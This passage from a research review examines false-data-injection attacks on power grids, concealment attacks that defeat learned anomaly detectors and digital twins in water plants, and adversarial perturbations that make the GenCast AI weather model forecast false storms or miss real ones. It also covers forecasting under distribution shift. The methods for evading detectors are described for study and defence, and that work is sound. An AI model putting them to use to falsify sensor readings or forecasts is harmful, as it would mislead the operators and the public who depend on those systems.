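This equals the original residual, so if the original readings pass the test, the falsified ones pass too, however large c is. In the two-meter case, H is a column of two ones and c is 30. The proof covers any test that uses only residuals, including the more elaborate methods engineers developed for natural errors in several meters at once.

An attacker may not need to alter many meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually insert a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10.

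The attack is hard to carry out. In the journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with every outage and maintenance job and which normally only the control centre holds. The attacker also has to alter readings at guarded sites such as substations, or on their way to the control centre. Experienced operators might notice that something is wrong, and the linear model is inaccurate for large grids. However, an attacker can also use the margin that the test leaves for noise. In the example, raising meter B alone from 104 to 110 gives a score of 5.6, below the threshold, and moves the estimate by 3.

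More recent work weakens two of these reservations. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) treats the full nonlinear equations. The readings that obey these equations form a surface within the space of all possible readings, and a residual measures the distance from that surface. A falsification that moves readings along the surface therefore keeps the residual small. Xiao and Weng also approximated the surface from past readings and the general form of the equations, without a model of the specific grid, and tested the result on simulated grids of 14 to 200 nodes. An operator who relies on keeping the configuration secret may therefore have less protection than the 2011 paper implies, although the attacker still needs past readings and access to the meters.

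Natural faults can go undetected in the same way. If both meters share a calibration drift, like the sensors in the earlier 10,000-feature example, their readings still agree and no alarm sounds.

### Detectors that learn normal operation

In water systems, researchers often let a model learn the relations between sensors from data. Much of this work uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons of treated water a minute in six stages, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). Two other common data sources are WADI, a water-distribution testbed at the same university, and BATADAL, a simulated dataset from a water-distribution network.

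Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied a typical detector on the BATADAL and WADI data in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it trains only on normal operation, it reconstructs familiar combinations well, such as a pump running and the tank behind it filling, and unfamiliar ones badly. It raises an alarm when the average squared reconstruction error stays high over a short window. This is again a residual test, with a learned model in place of H.

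On BATADAL, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps under attack (its recall), and 90% of its alarms were correct (its precision). On WADI, recall was 68% and precision 77%. The detector flagged about 1% of normal time steps in both datasets, which for WADI, with one reading per second, would mean about 14 minutes of false alarms a day. When Erba and colleagues ran it live on the testbed for seven hours without any attack, it gave two false alarms of ten minutes each, nearly 5% of the time. Seven hours is a very small sample, but the live rate is what an operator would experience.

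Some false alarms come from epistemic uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data, but control room operators see them as intrusion warnings. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) traces many false alarms on SWaT to one pump and the equipment around it, and suggests that the model treated any change in that pump as an attack. A model would do this if the pump hardly ever switched during training.

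### Drift and changed settings

Normal operation also changes after a model is trained. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists new process settings, ageing equipment and degrading sensors among the causes, and notes that the model's prediction error may rise only after the change. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that drift and ageing become apparent only in real deployments, so a test on a few days of testbed data is likely to miss them.

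A small sensor drift can cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector predicts the level of a tank once a minute and raises an alarm if the sensor reading differs from the prediction by more than 15 mm. If the differences are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 mm, it raises about four false alarms a day. A sensor drift of 5 mm increases this to about 33 a day, and a drift of 10 mm to about 230, although both drifts are below the alarm threshold.

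Detectors can also miss attacks when the process changes. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) tests a detector on a chemical-dosing process while varying the setpoint, the controller's target value. The detector caught 51 of 53 attacks (96.2%) with moderate random changes and 48 of 53 (90.6%) with changes over a wider range. The 100% reported for the original setting comes from a single case, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

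A detector that uses only sensor readings may be unable to tell a slow attack from an ageing sensor. Operators could allow for sensor drift by widening the alarm threshold, but this also lets an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without being detected. They could instead retrain the detector on recent data so that it treats the drift as normal, but it would also learn to accept any falsification slow enough to enter the training data. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, describe attacks that change a sensor value gradually over hours so that each reading looks normal. They also warn that an attacker can exploit the gap between an outdated model and the plant.

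### When the attacker knows about the detector

Erba and colleagues then let an attacker falsify sensor readings to hide an ongoing attack. They compared an attacker who knew the detector's model and thresholds with one who had observed normal operation and knew only that the detector used deep learning. They also limited some attackers to the sensors connected to one controller. The table gives the detector's recall.

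| Attacker | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays old readings on all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Knows the detector, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Does not know the detector, alters any sensor | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Knows the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Does not know the detector, alters one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker can replay old readings without knowing anything about the detector. Malikussaid and Sutiyo recount that the Stuxnet malware did something similar at an Iranian enrichment plant, where operators saw recordings of normal operation while the centrifuges were being damaged. But replay works reliably only when it covers almost all the sensors. On BATADAL, replaying readings from fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors increased the number of alarms because the replayed values contradicted the live ones.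 The other attackers avoided such contradictions, and on WADI an attacker who knew the detector needed to alter only 4 of 82 sensors to reduce its recall to 0.12.

In the live test, the detector caught four of five manipulations of the plant when nobody concealed them, but none when an attacker of either kind with access to all sensors concealed them.

A detector can score well on natural faults and still have this weakness. Faults occur independently of what the detector checks, so most disturb the relations it relies on, as the single faulty meter did, whereas an attacker looks for changes that leave those relations intact. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, likewise notes that purely statistical detectors struggle to distinguish precise, intermittent attacks from ordinary disturbances.

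Adding recorded attacks to the training data is of limited help. Wolsing and colleagues trained a detector on data from a miniature gas pipeline. Its recall was 0.987 with about 48,000 attack samples, but only about 0.44 with 5,000. They think the detector mostly recognised the specific attacks it had seen. No real plant could safely collect 48,000 attack samples, and an adaptive attacker would use different attacks anyway.

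### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model that runs alongside a plant and predicts what the plant's sensors should show. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Digital Twin Degradation*, trained one on normal operation to predict the next readings from the last 50. Their detector adds up the prediction errors over time and sounds an alarm when they persist. An attack counts as detected if at least one alarm sounds during the attack. By this measure, the detector found all 35 attacks on SWaT, 48 of 50 on an industrial testbed called HAI, and 2 of 5 on BATADAL.

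Kampourakis and colleagues also delayed the twin's inputs by ten time steps to imitate a slow network. The detector still found all 35 attacks on SWaT, and it now found 49 of 50 on HAI and 4 of 5 on BATADAL. They suggest that the delay can make attacks more visible, but the false alarms suggest a simpler explanation, that the detector was sounding very often. After sounding, it holds the alarm for 10 steps and then pauses for 50, so it seems able to start at most one alarm every 60 steps, or on 1.67% of steps. The false-alarm rate with delayed inputs was 1.67% on HAI and BATADAL and 1.65% on SWaT. If this rate counts alarm starts per time step, as its definition suggests, the detector was sounding almost as often as it could, even when nothing was wrong. An alarm that sounded for 10 out of every 60 steps regardless of the readings would overlap any attack longer than 50 steps, and so would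 appear to detect it.

The false-alarm rate on SWaT was already 1.38% without the delay, so the perfect score there is also weak evidence. The HAI result without the delay is more convincing because the false-alarm rate was only 0.48%. The detector is not designed to distinguish attacks from harmless faults in the data link. Kampourakis and colleagues also exclude attackers who compromise both the plant and its digital twin.

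Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, built a digital twin that models which parts of the plant affect which others, instead of relying on correlations alone. They report 74% fewer false positives and F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1) of 0.944 on SWaT and 0.902 on WADI. These high scores are not comparable with Erba and colleagues' recall under attack, because scores on recorded attacks are weak evidence of how well the twin would detect an attacker who adapts to it.

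### From the testbed to the plant

The attacks in such tests can be few and short. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), which adds a language model to a digital twin, uses four staged attacks on data resembling SWaT's. One of them, a "slow" sensor drift, lasts 80 readings, whereas a real sensor can drift for months. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) finds that no family of detectors is best everywhere and that results from different papers are hard to compare.

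Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested how well detection results from a simulated chemical process carry over to a real plant that circulates liquid sodium. He applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from both and compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, with disturbances kept within each sensor's permitted range, the classical statistical detectors as a group reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances in the simulator, while the neural networks reached at least 0.89 on two. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst.

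The detectors ranked similarly on both systems, so a simulator may help an operator choose one. But the detection rate used in a safety argument has to be measured on the plant itself. Even that rate would overstate how well the detector catches a determined attacker, because Blakely's disturbances imitate attacks but do not adapt to the detector.

### Measurements the attacker cannot reach

A twin that learns from the plant's readings and checks those same readings is only partly independent of them. Conservation of mass gives a firmer check, because it does not depend on training data. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned twin of SWaT with a separate monitor that compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow in and out. With the inlet valve open and the pump running, 2.5 cubic metres an hour flow in and 1.8 flow out, so the tank should gain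 0.7 an hour. If someone freezes the reported level, the mismatch is 0.7, twice the monitor's limit of 0.35.

But an attacker who makes the tank appear to gain 0.4 an hour stays under the limit and hides 3 cubic metres in ten hours. The monitor also reads the valve and pump states over Modbus, an old industrial protocol that, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out, cannot check who sent a message. An attacker who can also falsify those signals can make the balance add up.

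BALLAST is mainly a network defence. It keeps changing the plant's network addresses to hinder intruders, and the digital twin blocks changes that could disturb the plant. The 50 simulated runs had no safety violations, but with so few runs the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

In a power grid, independent measurements limit an attacker to the margin for noise if they come from meters the attacker cannot alter and are enough by themselves to determine the grid's state. A falsification passes unnoticed if it equals Hc, and it must be zero at every secure meter. When the secure meters determine the state, both conditions can hold only if c is zero. In the two-meter example, if meter B is secure and reads 104, raising meter A to 130 gives residuals of 13 and a score of about 38. Operators would also know to believe meter B.

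Encryption alone does not make sensor data secure. Malikussaid and Sutiyo note that a compromised sensor can put a valid digital signature on false data, so the signature proves only where the reading came from. A second meter on the same network or with the same calibration adds little protection, because one intrusion or one mistake can affect both. A technician with a separately calibrated portable gauge can find out whether a reading is wrong, but to tell a fault from a falsification, the operator also has to examine the sensor and the network it reports through.

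## An AI weather forecast misled by changes as small as measurement noise

The readings behind a global weather forecast come from land stations, buoys, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites that belong to many countries, so a weather service cannot send a technician to check a doubtful one with a second instrument, as a plant operator can. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) examines what someone who tampers with a small part of this data could do to GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. In simulations, changes far smaller than ordinary measurement error made GenCast predict storms, heat and heavy rain that were not coming, and miss a real cyclone.

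Grid operators use weather forecasts to estimate wind and solar power output, airlines to plan flights, and emergency services to decide whether to evacuate people. A false storm warning could disrupt all three, and people could die if a storm arrived without warning.

### Merging the observations

Weather instruments are unevenly spaced, but a forecasting model needs values at evenly spaced points. Imgrund and colleagues used a grid with a point at every degree of latitude and longitude. It has 65,160 points and more than five million values, such as temperature and wind at several heights.

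Weather services fill this grid by data assimilation, which combines new observations with a short forecast from the previous grid. The more accurate source counts for more. For a single temperature, if the two errors are independent, the merged value is

merged = forecast + K × (reading − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_r²)

Here σ_f and σ_r are the standard deviations of the errors in the forecast and the reading. If the short forecast gives 18 °C with σ_f = 1 °C, and a nearby station reads 20 °C with σ_r = 2 °C, then K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the merged temperature is 18.4 °C. If someone raises the station's reading by 0.5 °C, the merged temperature rises by 0.1 °C, so merging reduces the effect of a false reading but does not remove it.

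Real systems estimate all the values together. They also run quality checks for readings that are inconsistent with neighbouring stations, earlier readings or the best estimate so far.

Satellites supply about 90% of the data. A satellite in polar orbit passes over the whole planet about every 12 hours, so anyone who controlled one could slightly influence every part of the grid. Around a hundred weather satellites contribute to the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

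### How GenCast produces an ensemble

GenCast takes two grids, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and, guided by the two input grids, removes the noise in 40 steps until a plausible weather map remains. GenCast then feeds its prediction back in to forecast the following 12 hours, and so on.

Different random noise produces a different forecast, and together these forecasts make up the ensemble. Scott (2026) points out in *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that even the most powerful AI cannot eliminate the uncertainty in predicting the atmosphere, so forecasters still need the ensemble to measure it.

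Traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, whereas the latest AI models produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. According to Imgrund and colleagues, GenCast also outperforms ECMWF's traditional ensemble on both everyday and extreme weather.

### What the attacker knows and can change

In the threat model, the attacker wants a false forecast for a particular region and knows everything about GenCast, including its internal parameters. Such knowledge is realistic because Google and other developers have published their leading weather models. Without it, the attacker would have to experiment on the live system, which produces one forecast every 12 hours. At that rate, even 1,000 trials, which is few for this kind of attack, would take 500 days.

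The attacker can alter the two latest grids within two limits. For each variable, the changes must average zero over the grid, so the attacker cannot make the whole planet warmer. Their standard deviation must also stay within a perturbation budget. Imgrund and colleagues reasoned that one satellite out of a hundred accounts for about 1% of the total observation error, and to be cautious they set the budget at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the short forecast's error. If that standard deviation is 1 °C for temperature, the temperature changes can have a standard deviation of at most 0.0025 °C.

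The experiment limits the size of the attack's changes but not their number, so the attack can spread them over all five million values. The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which sounds like a few false readings among many correct ones, but the percentages in the results refer to the amount of added noise. Searching for a handful of bad readings would therefore be the wrong way to detect the attack.

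### False storms and a diverted hurricane

Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, and chose a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the grids two days before that time. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than the 99th percentile of each year's largest departures, averaged over the globe.

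| | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Average increase at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm |

These are averages, and the paper does not give the share of attempts that succeeded. It reports that even the most resistant places needed less than the maximum noise, averaged over the three variables. Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise. The thresholds are the same worldwide, so the same amount of rain counts as extreme in a desert city and in a tropical one.

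Two older methods of attacking diffusion models did much worse. Neither produced extreme wind or rain within the budget, and only one produced extreme heat. Someone who tested GenCast with only these methods might have concluded that it was fairly robust. The weak gradient disturber in the power-grid experiment could have misled testers in the same way.

The GenCast study does not compare its attack with random noise of equal size, although this would have been easy to add. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) includes random noise among the attacks it tests on a model covering 1,320 points in North America. GenCast forecasts well from its usual input grids, which probably contain errors hundreds of times larger than the attacker's changes. This indirect evidence suggests that random noise no larger than those changes should do very little on average, because its effects mostly cancel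 out, while those of coordinated changes add up.

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to conceal three real disasters, using the full budget two and a half days before each event peaked. Without the attack, GenCast predicted all three correctly.

For Hurricane Katrina, which struck near New Orleans in 2005, the researchers looked for input changes that would lower the predicted wind there and raise it at another point on the coast. The forecast track moved to that point. They located the storm by its lowest air pressure, which the attack had not targeted, so GenCast had apparently moved the whole storm and not only its wind.

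For Cyclone Amphan, which hit India and Bangladesh in 2020, the attack removed all the predicted rain from the target region. The maps for the intervening hours showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land, which a forecaster might well have believed. The third attempt was less convincing. It removed the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast but left temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would surely question in midsummer. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that aiming for a specific temperature would avoid this overshoot.

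### What happens to the ensemble

GenCast's ensemble members all start from the same two grids and differ only in their random noise, so if someone has falsified those grids, every member starts from false data.

Imgrund and colleagues ran five ensemble members and reported the median change, so we know only that at least three of the five forecasts changed. Suppose the members originally predict winds of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 m/s, and the attack adds 30 m/s to some or all of them.

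| | Members' forecasts (m/s) | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.4 |
| All five members move | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 1.4 |
| Three members move | 8, 9, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 15.9 |

The ensemble's median is the same whether an attack moves all five members or only three. If all five move together, the spread does not change, and the false storm looks as certain to forecasters as the true forecast did. If only three move, the spread is eleven times as wide, which gives forecasters good reason to be suspicious. The paper does not report the spread, so it does not establish which happened.

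Most members probably moved together. The attack draws new random noise at each of its 50 rounds of refinement, so it favours changes that work whatever noise a member starts from. Starting each member from a slightly different grid might not help much either, because those grids would all be scattered around the same falsified grid.

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, are more hopeful about ensembles. Their white paper, reviewed by two ECMWF specialists, is part of Destination Earth, an EU programme to simulate the planet. They argue that an attacker who has to mislead several models may find no change within natural noise that works on most of them, and that a wide spread between forecasts could reveal an attack that misled only some. But this applies to an ensemble of different models,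 and five runs of GenCast have the same weaknesses. Even different models may share some weaknesses. In the power-grid tests by Pan and colleagues, an adversary trained against one agent also did great damage to another.

### Looking for the added noise

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a weather service could detect the attack from the extra noise in the grid. They assumed that the natural error has a constant variance that the service knows exactly, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice. For each case, they used the smallest amount of noise that would produce an extreme forecast, even if it exceeded the budget. The test detected 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain. The two older attacks generally needed far more noise, so the test caught them in at least 95% of cases, except for one method's attacks on temperature,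 of which it caught 46%.

The low rates are expected. Noise at 0.25% of the natural standard deviation increases the total variance by only 0.0025², or about six parts in a million. By chance alone, a variance calculated from five million independent values varies by about √(2/5,000,000), or 0.06%, a hundred times as much. A test of the total variance therefore has almost no chance of detecting an attack that stays within the budget.

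However, the attacker took care not to change the total variance, so a different kind of test might do better. Wind, pressure and temperature are physically related, and the attack does not have to respect those relations. Mahendran and colleagues, who call the attack's ability to evade monitoring "claimed", suggest comparing incoming data with earlier states and with nearby stations. Imgrund and colleagues agree that physical inconsistencies could reveal an attack, but point out that natural errors violate the same relations. Those errors are hundreds of times larger than the attack, and a check at a single point has to tolerate them, so physical checks could work only by combining weak evidence from very many points.

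The forecast itself may show signs of an attack. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, a conference abstract for the European Geosciences Union, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked predictions of tropical cyclones by GraphCast, another Google model. They could steer the storms, but temperature and wind changed less sharply across the storms than in a real cyclone. AI models tend to blur storms anyway, and the attack only increased the blurring, so a defender may find this sign hard to rely on.

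Attackers can also hide their changes better. Deng and colleagues found that an earlier method left visible changes to the input far from the region it targeted. Their own method makes larger changes to the fine detail of the data and smaller ones to the broad pattern, which keeps the input closer to the original while having a similar effect on the forecast. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report in *Forecasting Fails* that small changes to the starting conditions can push a forecast towards a chosen target, so the problem does not seem to be confined to GenCast.

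### From the merged grid back to the satellite

The most serious doubt about the GenCast study is that the attack changes the merged grid directly. A real attacker would control only some of the readings, which would still have to pass through quality control and merging. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the changes they allow are smaller than the influence of an average satellite.

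This addresses the size of the changes but not their pattern, which has to be precise across millions of values, including winds at many heights. A satellite measures radiation, and data assimilation infers the weather from those measurements and combines it with other sources and the short forecast. It may be impossible to produce the required pattern by changing one satellite's data, or data assimilation may smooth the pattern away. Imgrund and colleagues claim on a conference poster that a single satellite can reliably control any aspect of the forecast, but the experiment does not support a claim that strong.

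Timing is another difficulty. The published algorithm starts from the true grids, which an attacker would not yet have while tampering with the readings. The paper proposes using forecasts of those grids instead, which would presumably make the attack somewhat less accurate. Weather services also keep issuing new forecasts, so the attacker would have to keep tampering until someone acted on a false one. Repeated tampering could help the attacker, because each merged grid carries over information from earlier ones and smaller changes could build up over several days.

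Mahendran and colleagues state that nobody has seen such an attack outside theoretical studies, and that one would usually also require a security breach. The known cases of suspected tampering are much cruder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that on 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that of the rest of Paris, and an anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket won $21,398 by betting on a high of 22 °C. Meteorologists concluded that the rise could not be natural. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that users of a French weather forum had flagged the irregular data, and that the national weather service filed a complaint after inspecting the station.

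The suspected target in Paris was the official temperature record, not an AI forecast, and quality control is best at catching errors like a sudden jump at one station. But the case shows that people may tamper with weather data for modest sums. In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, an opinion article in MIT Technology Review, Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues (2026) worry more about someone altering readings at many stations at once, each by a plausible amount. They note that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule. Dramsch works on ECMWF's own AI model, so this concern is not limited to security researchers.

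### The advice to wait

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless weather services can fully trust their data sources. Weather services have not waited. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched a group of global AI models in late 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026). ECMWF has developed an AI model, AIFS, in addition to its physics-based one. Mahendran and colleagues recommend access controls, continuous monitoring, trial attacks by friendly teams and voluntary codes of conduct, rather than a delay.

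A physics-based model could be used to check the AI model. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physics-based models possible in principle but say they would take too much time and computing power to be practical, whereas the structure of an AI model lets an attacker calculate directly which changes will have the greatest effect. Imgrund and colleagues doubt that the check would be enough. If a service consulted the physics-based model only when the AI model predicted an extreme, it would miss any storm that an attacker had concealed. If the two models disagreed, the AI model might be right, since it sometimes predicts extremes earlier.

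The first objection no longer applies if the service runs both models every time. The second is a good reason not to treat a disagreement between the models as proof of an attack, but a disagreement would still prompt forecasters to look more closely.

The check also assumes that the same changes would not mislead the physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues could have tested this by starting such a model from their falsified grids. The atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, so a good model should sometimes respond strongly to them. If the physics-based model predicted the same false storm, the check would fail and machine learning would not be at fault. This seems unlikely for a rise of 24.6 °C within two days, but a model's ordinary errors don't reliably show how it will behave in the worst case.

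An April 2026 study in *Science Advances*, cited by Mother Jones, gives another reason to keep physics-based models in use. It found that AI models underperform on record-breaking weather because they tend to predict something closer to past events. This is epistemic uncertainty, and like a successful attack, it can lead to a forecast that misses a dangerous heat wave.

Fewer observations give each one more influence on the merged grid and leave less data to check a falsified reading against. In the same article, which the Guardian originally published, former NOAA official Monica Medina says weather data collection has declined under the Trump administration, while a National Weather Service spokesperson says a wealth of data still comes in every day.

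Researchers at ECMWF are also working on models that forecast directly from observations, without data assimilation. Kuglitsch and colleagues warn that this would remove a step that currently filters out bad data. It would also help an attacker, who could then calculate the most effective changes to the raw readings directly. The GenCast attack might not survive the merging of observations, but that doubt would not apply to a system that skips this step.

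## Forecasting electricity demand when conditions are unlike the past

Grid operators also use weather forecasts to predict electricity demand, which depends heavily on heating and air conditioning. An operator forecasts the next day's demand hour by hour and subtracts the expected wind and solar output. Other power stations must supply the remainder, called the net demand. Some take many hours to start, so the operator commits them a day ahead, together with spare capacity (the reserve) in case the forecast is too low. Even without an attacker or a faulty sensor, the forecast can be badly wrong because the next day is unlike the days the model learned from.

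### From a forecast to a reserve

An operator needs more than a single-value demand forecast, such as 1000 MW, to decide how much reserve to hold. A probabilistic forecast provides the extra information by including quantiles. For example, demand has a 99% chance of staying below the 99% quantile.

Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, use a standard rule to set the reserve from such a forecast. Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs c_R and each megawatt of shortfall costs c_S. Another megawatt of reserve always costs c_R, but it saves c_S only if demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve already held. It is worth adding as long as the probability of a shortfall is above c_R/c_S. The reserve with the lowest expected cost is therefore the 1 − c_R/c_S quantile of the amount by which demand exceeds the forecast.

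If a shortfall costs 100 times as much as reserve, the operator should hold enough reserve to cover 99% of cases. In the earlier heat-wave example, each model gave a standard deviation of 30 MW, but the total standard deviation was 77 MW. If errors are normally distributed, the operator needs 2.33 × 77 = 179 MW of reserve. An operator who relied on the 30 MW figure would hold only 2.33 × 30 = 70 MW, and would fall short about 18% of the time instead of 1%.

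Wind and solar forecasts add their own errors. If demand forecast errors have a standard deviation of 30 MW, wind forecast errors have one of 40 MW, and the two are independent, the error in net demand has a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 MW. But if the same weather pattern raises demand and reduces wind, the errors add up, and the standard deviation could be as high as 70 MW.

### How models estimate their own uncertainty

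Quantile regression trains a model to predict a quantile directly. It uses the pinball loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. For an outcome y, a forecast q and a quantile level τ:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.99, a forecast that is 10 MW too low has a loss of 9.9, and one that is 10 MW too high has a loss of 0.1. This loss is the same as the cost in the reserve rule, apart from a constant factor and a term that the forecaster cannot influence. A model trained with it therefore learns the cheapest reserve for conditions like those in its training data.

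A neural network can also predict a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each input x. The usual loss assumes normally distributed errors:

loss = ln σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²)

The first term penalises a wide spread, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the spread. If the forecast is off by 60 MW, the loss is 5.4 for σ = 30, 4.6 for σ = 60 and 4.9 for σ = 120, so the network has the lowest loss when σ matches the typical size of its errors.

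Models that predict quantiles or a standard deviation σ capture aleatoric uncertainty, including how it varies with the hour or the temperature, but they have no term for epistemic uncertainty. For an input far from the training data, the predicted quantile or σ is itself an extrapolation, and nothing in the training makes the forecast interval wider. An ensemble captures epistemic uncertainty, except where its members share a mistake.

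Conformal prediction can correct any of these forecasts afterwards. Suppose a forecaster sets aside 99 past days that the model did not train on and sorts the model's errors on those days by size, ignoring sign. The interval for tomorrow extends above and below the forecast by the 90th smallest error. If tomorrow and the 99 days are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 days is equally likely, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being inside the interval.

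This argument works for any model and any error distribution. It is useful because training with the pinball loss does not ensure that intervals contain the intended share of outcomes, as *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) points out. But the argument requires exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that if a harder-to-predict group makes up more of the future cases than of the past ones, coverage (the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals) will be too low.

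| Method | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | yes | no |
| Network that predicts its own variance | yes | no |
| Ensemble | if each member also predicts a spread | only where members disagree |
| Conformal prediction | yes, but mixed with epistemic | only as far as past errors reflect it |

### The lockdowns of 2020

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a model that adds up separately learned effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such models usually have an average error of about 1%. In the first few weeks of the lockdown, the error rose to around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

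If errors are normally distributed, an average error of 1% implies a 90% interval of about 2% on either side of the forecast. The average error in those weeks was more than twice that 2% margin, so most outcomes would probably have been outside the interval.

The California grid operator CAISO (2020) compared actual demand with its model's estimate for the same weather without a stay-at-home order. Demand was 4.5% to 7.4% lower on weekdays and 1.3% to 3.8% lower at weekends. Invenia's *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020) found that forecast errors at three other US operators jumped at 6 a.m., because the forecasts still included the usual morning rise. CAISO reported no effect on reliability. Forecasts that are too high mostly waste money, so the lockdowns were a mild test in that respect.

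The French demand curve on a lockdown Tuesday looked much like a Saturday's, and the model's training data included hundreds of Saturdays. But the model could not predict the resemblance, because none of its inputs recorded whether people were at work. More data from before 2020 would not have helped. Obst and colleagues instead adjusted the French model using data from Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier.

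They also updated the model continuously with a Kalman filter, a method that corrects a model's weights after each new observation. The variance of its forecast has two parts:

Var(y) = σ² + f(x)ᵀ P f(x)

Here σ² is the noise in demand (aleatoric uncertainty), f(x) is the list of learned effects for the current inputs, and P is the uncertainty about their weights (epistemic uncertainty). The formula that updates P uses the inputs and an assumed rate of change in the weights, but not the latest forecast errors, so several days of 5% errors would not widen the range. Obst and colleagues solved this by adding a large amount to P at the start of the lockdown, which also made the filter respond faster to new observations. They report that their methods brought accuracy close to its pre-pandemic level.

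*Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) reports that the New York operator took a similar approach. It trained its models further and compared the model in use with a separate "COVID Model". This approach works if someone knows when conditions have changed. A lockdown has an official start date, but many other changes do not.

### Winter Storm Elliott

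Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of North America just before Christmas. PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic region, combines the forecasts of several models trained on three years of data, and staff then adjust the result. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives the figures for its peak on 23 December. S&P Global (2023) gives the figures for the Texas operator, ERCOT, and for MISO, which covers much of the Midwest.

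| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error (% of actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, 23 December, before staff adjustment | 124,600 | 136,010 | 8.4 |
| PJM, 23 December, after staff adjustment | 127,000 | 136,010 | 6.6 |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5.6 |
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 8.0 |

A PJM spokesperson had earlier told S&P Global that the peak was roughly 140,500 MW, which would make PJM's error even larger. According to Power Magazine, federal regulators found that one operator's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6% too low.

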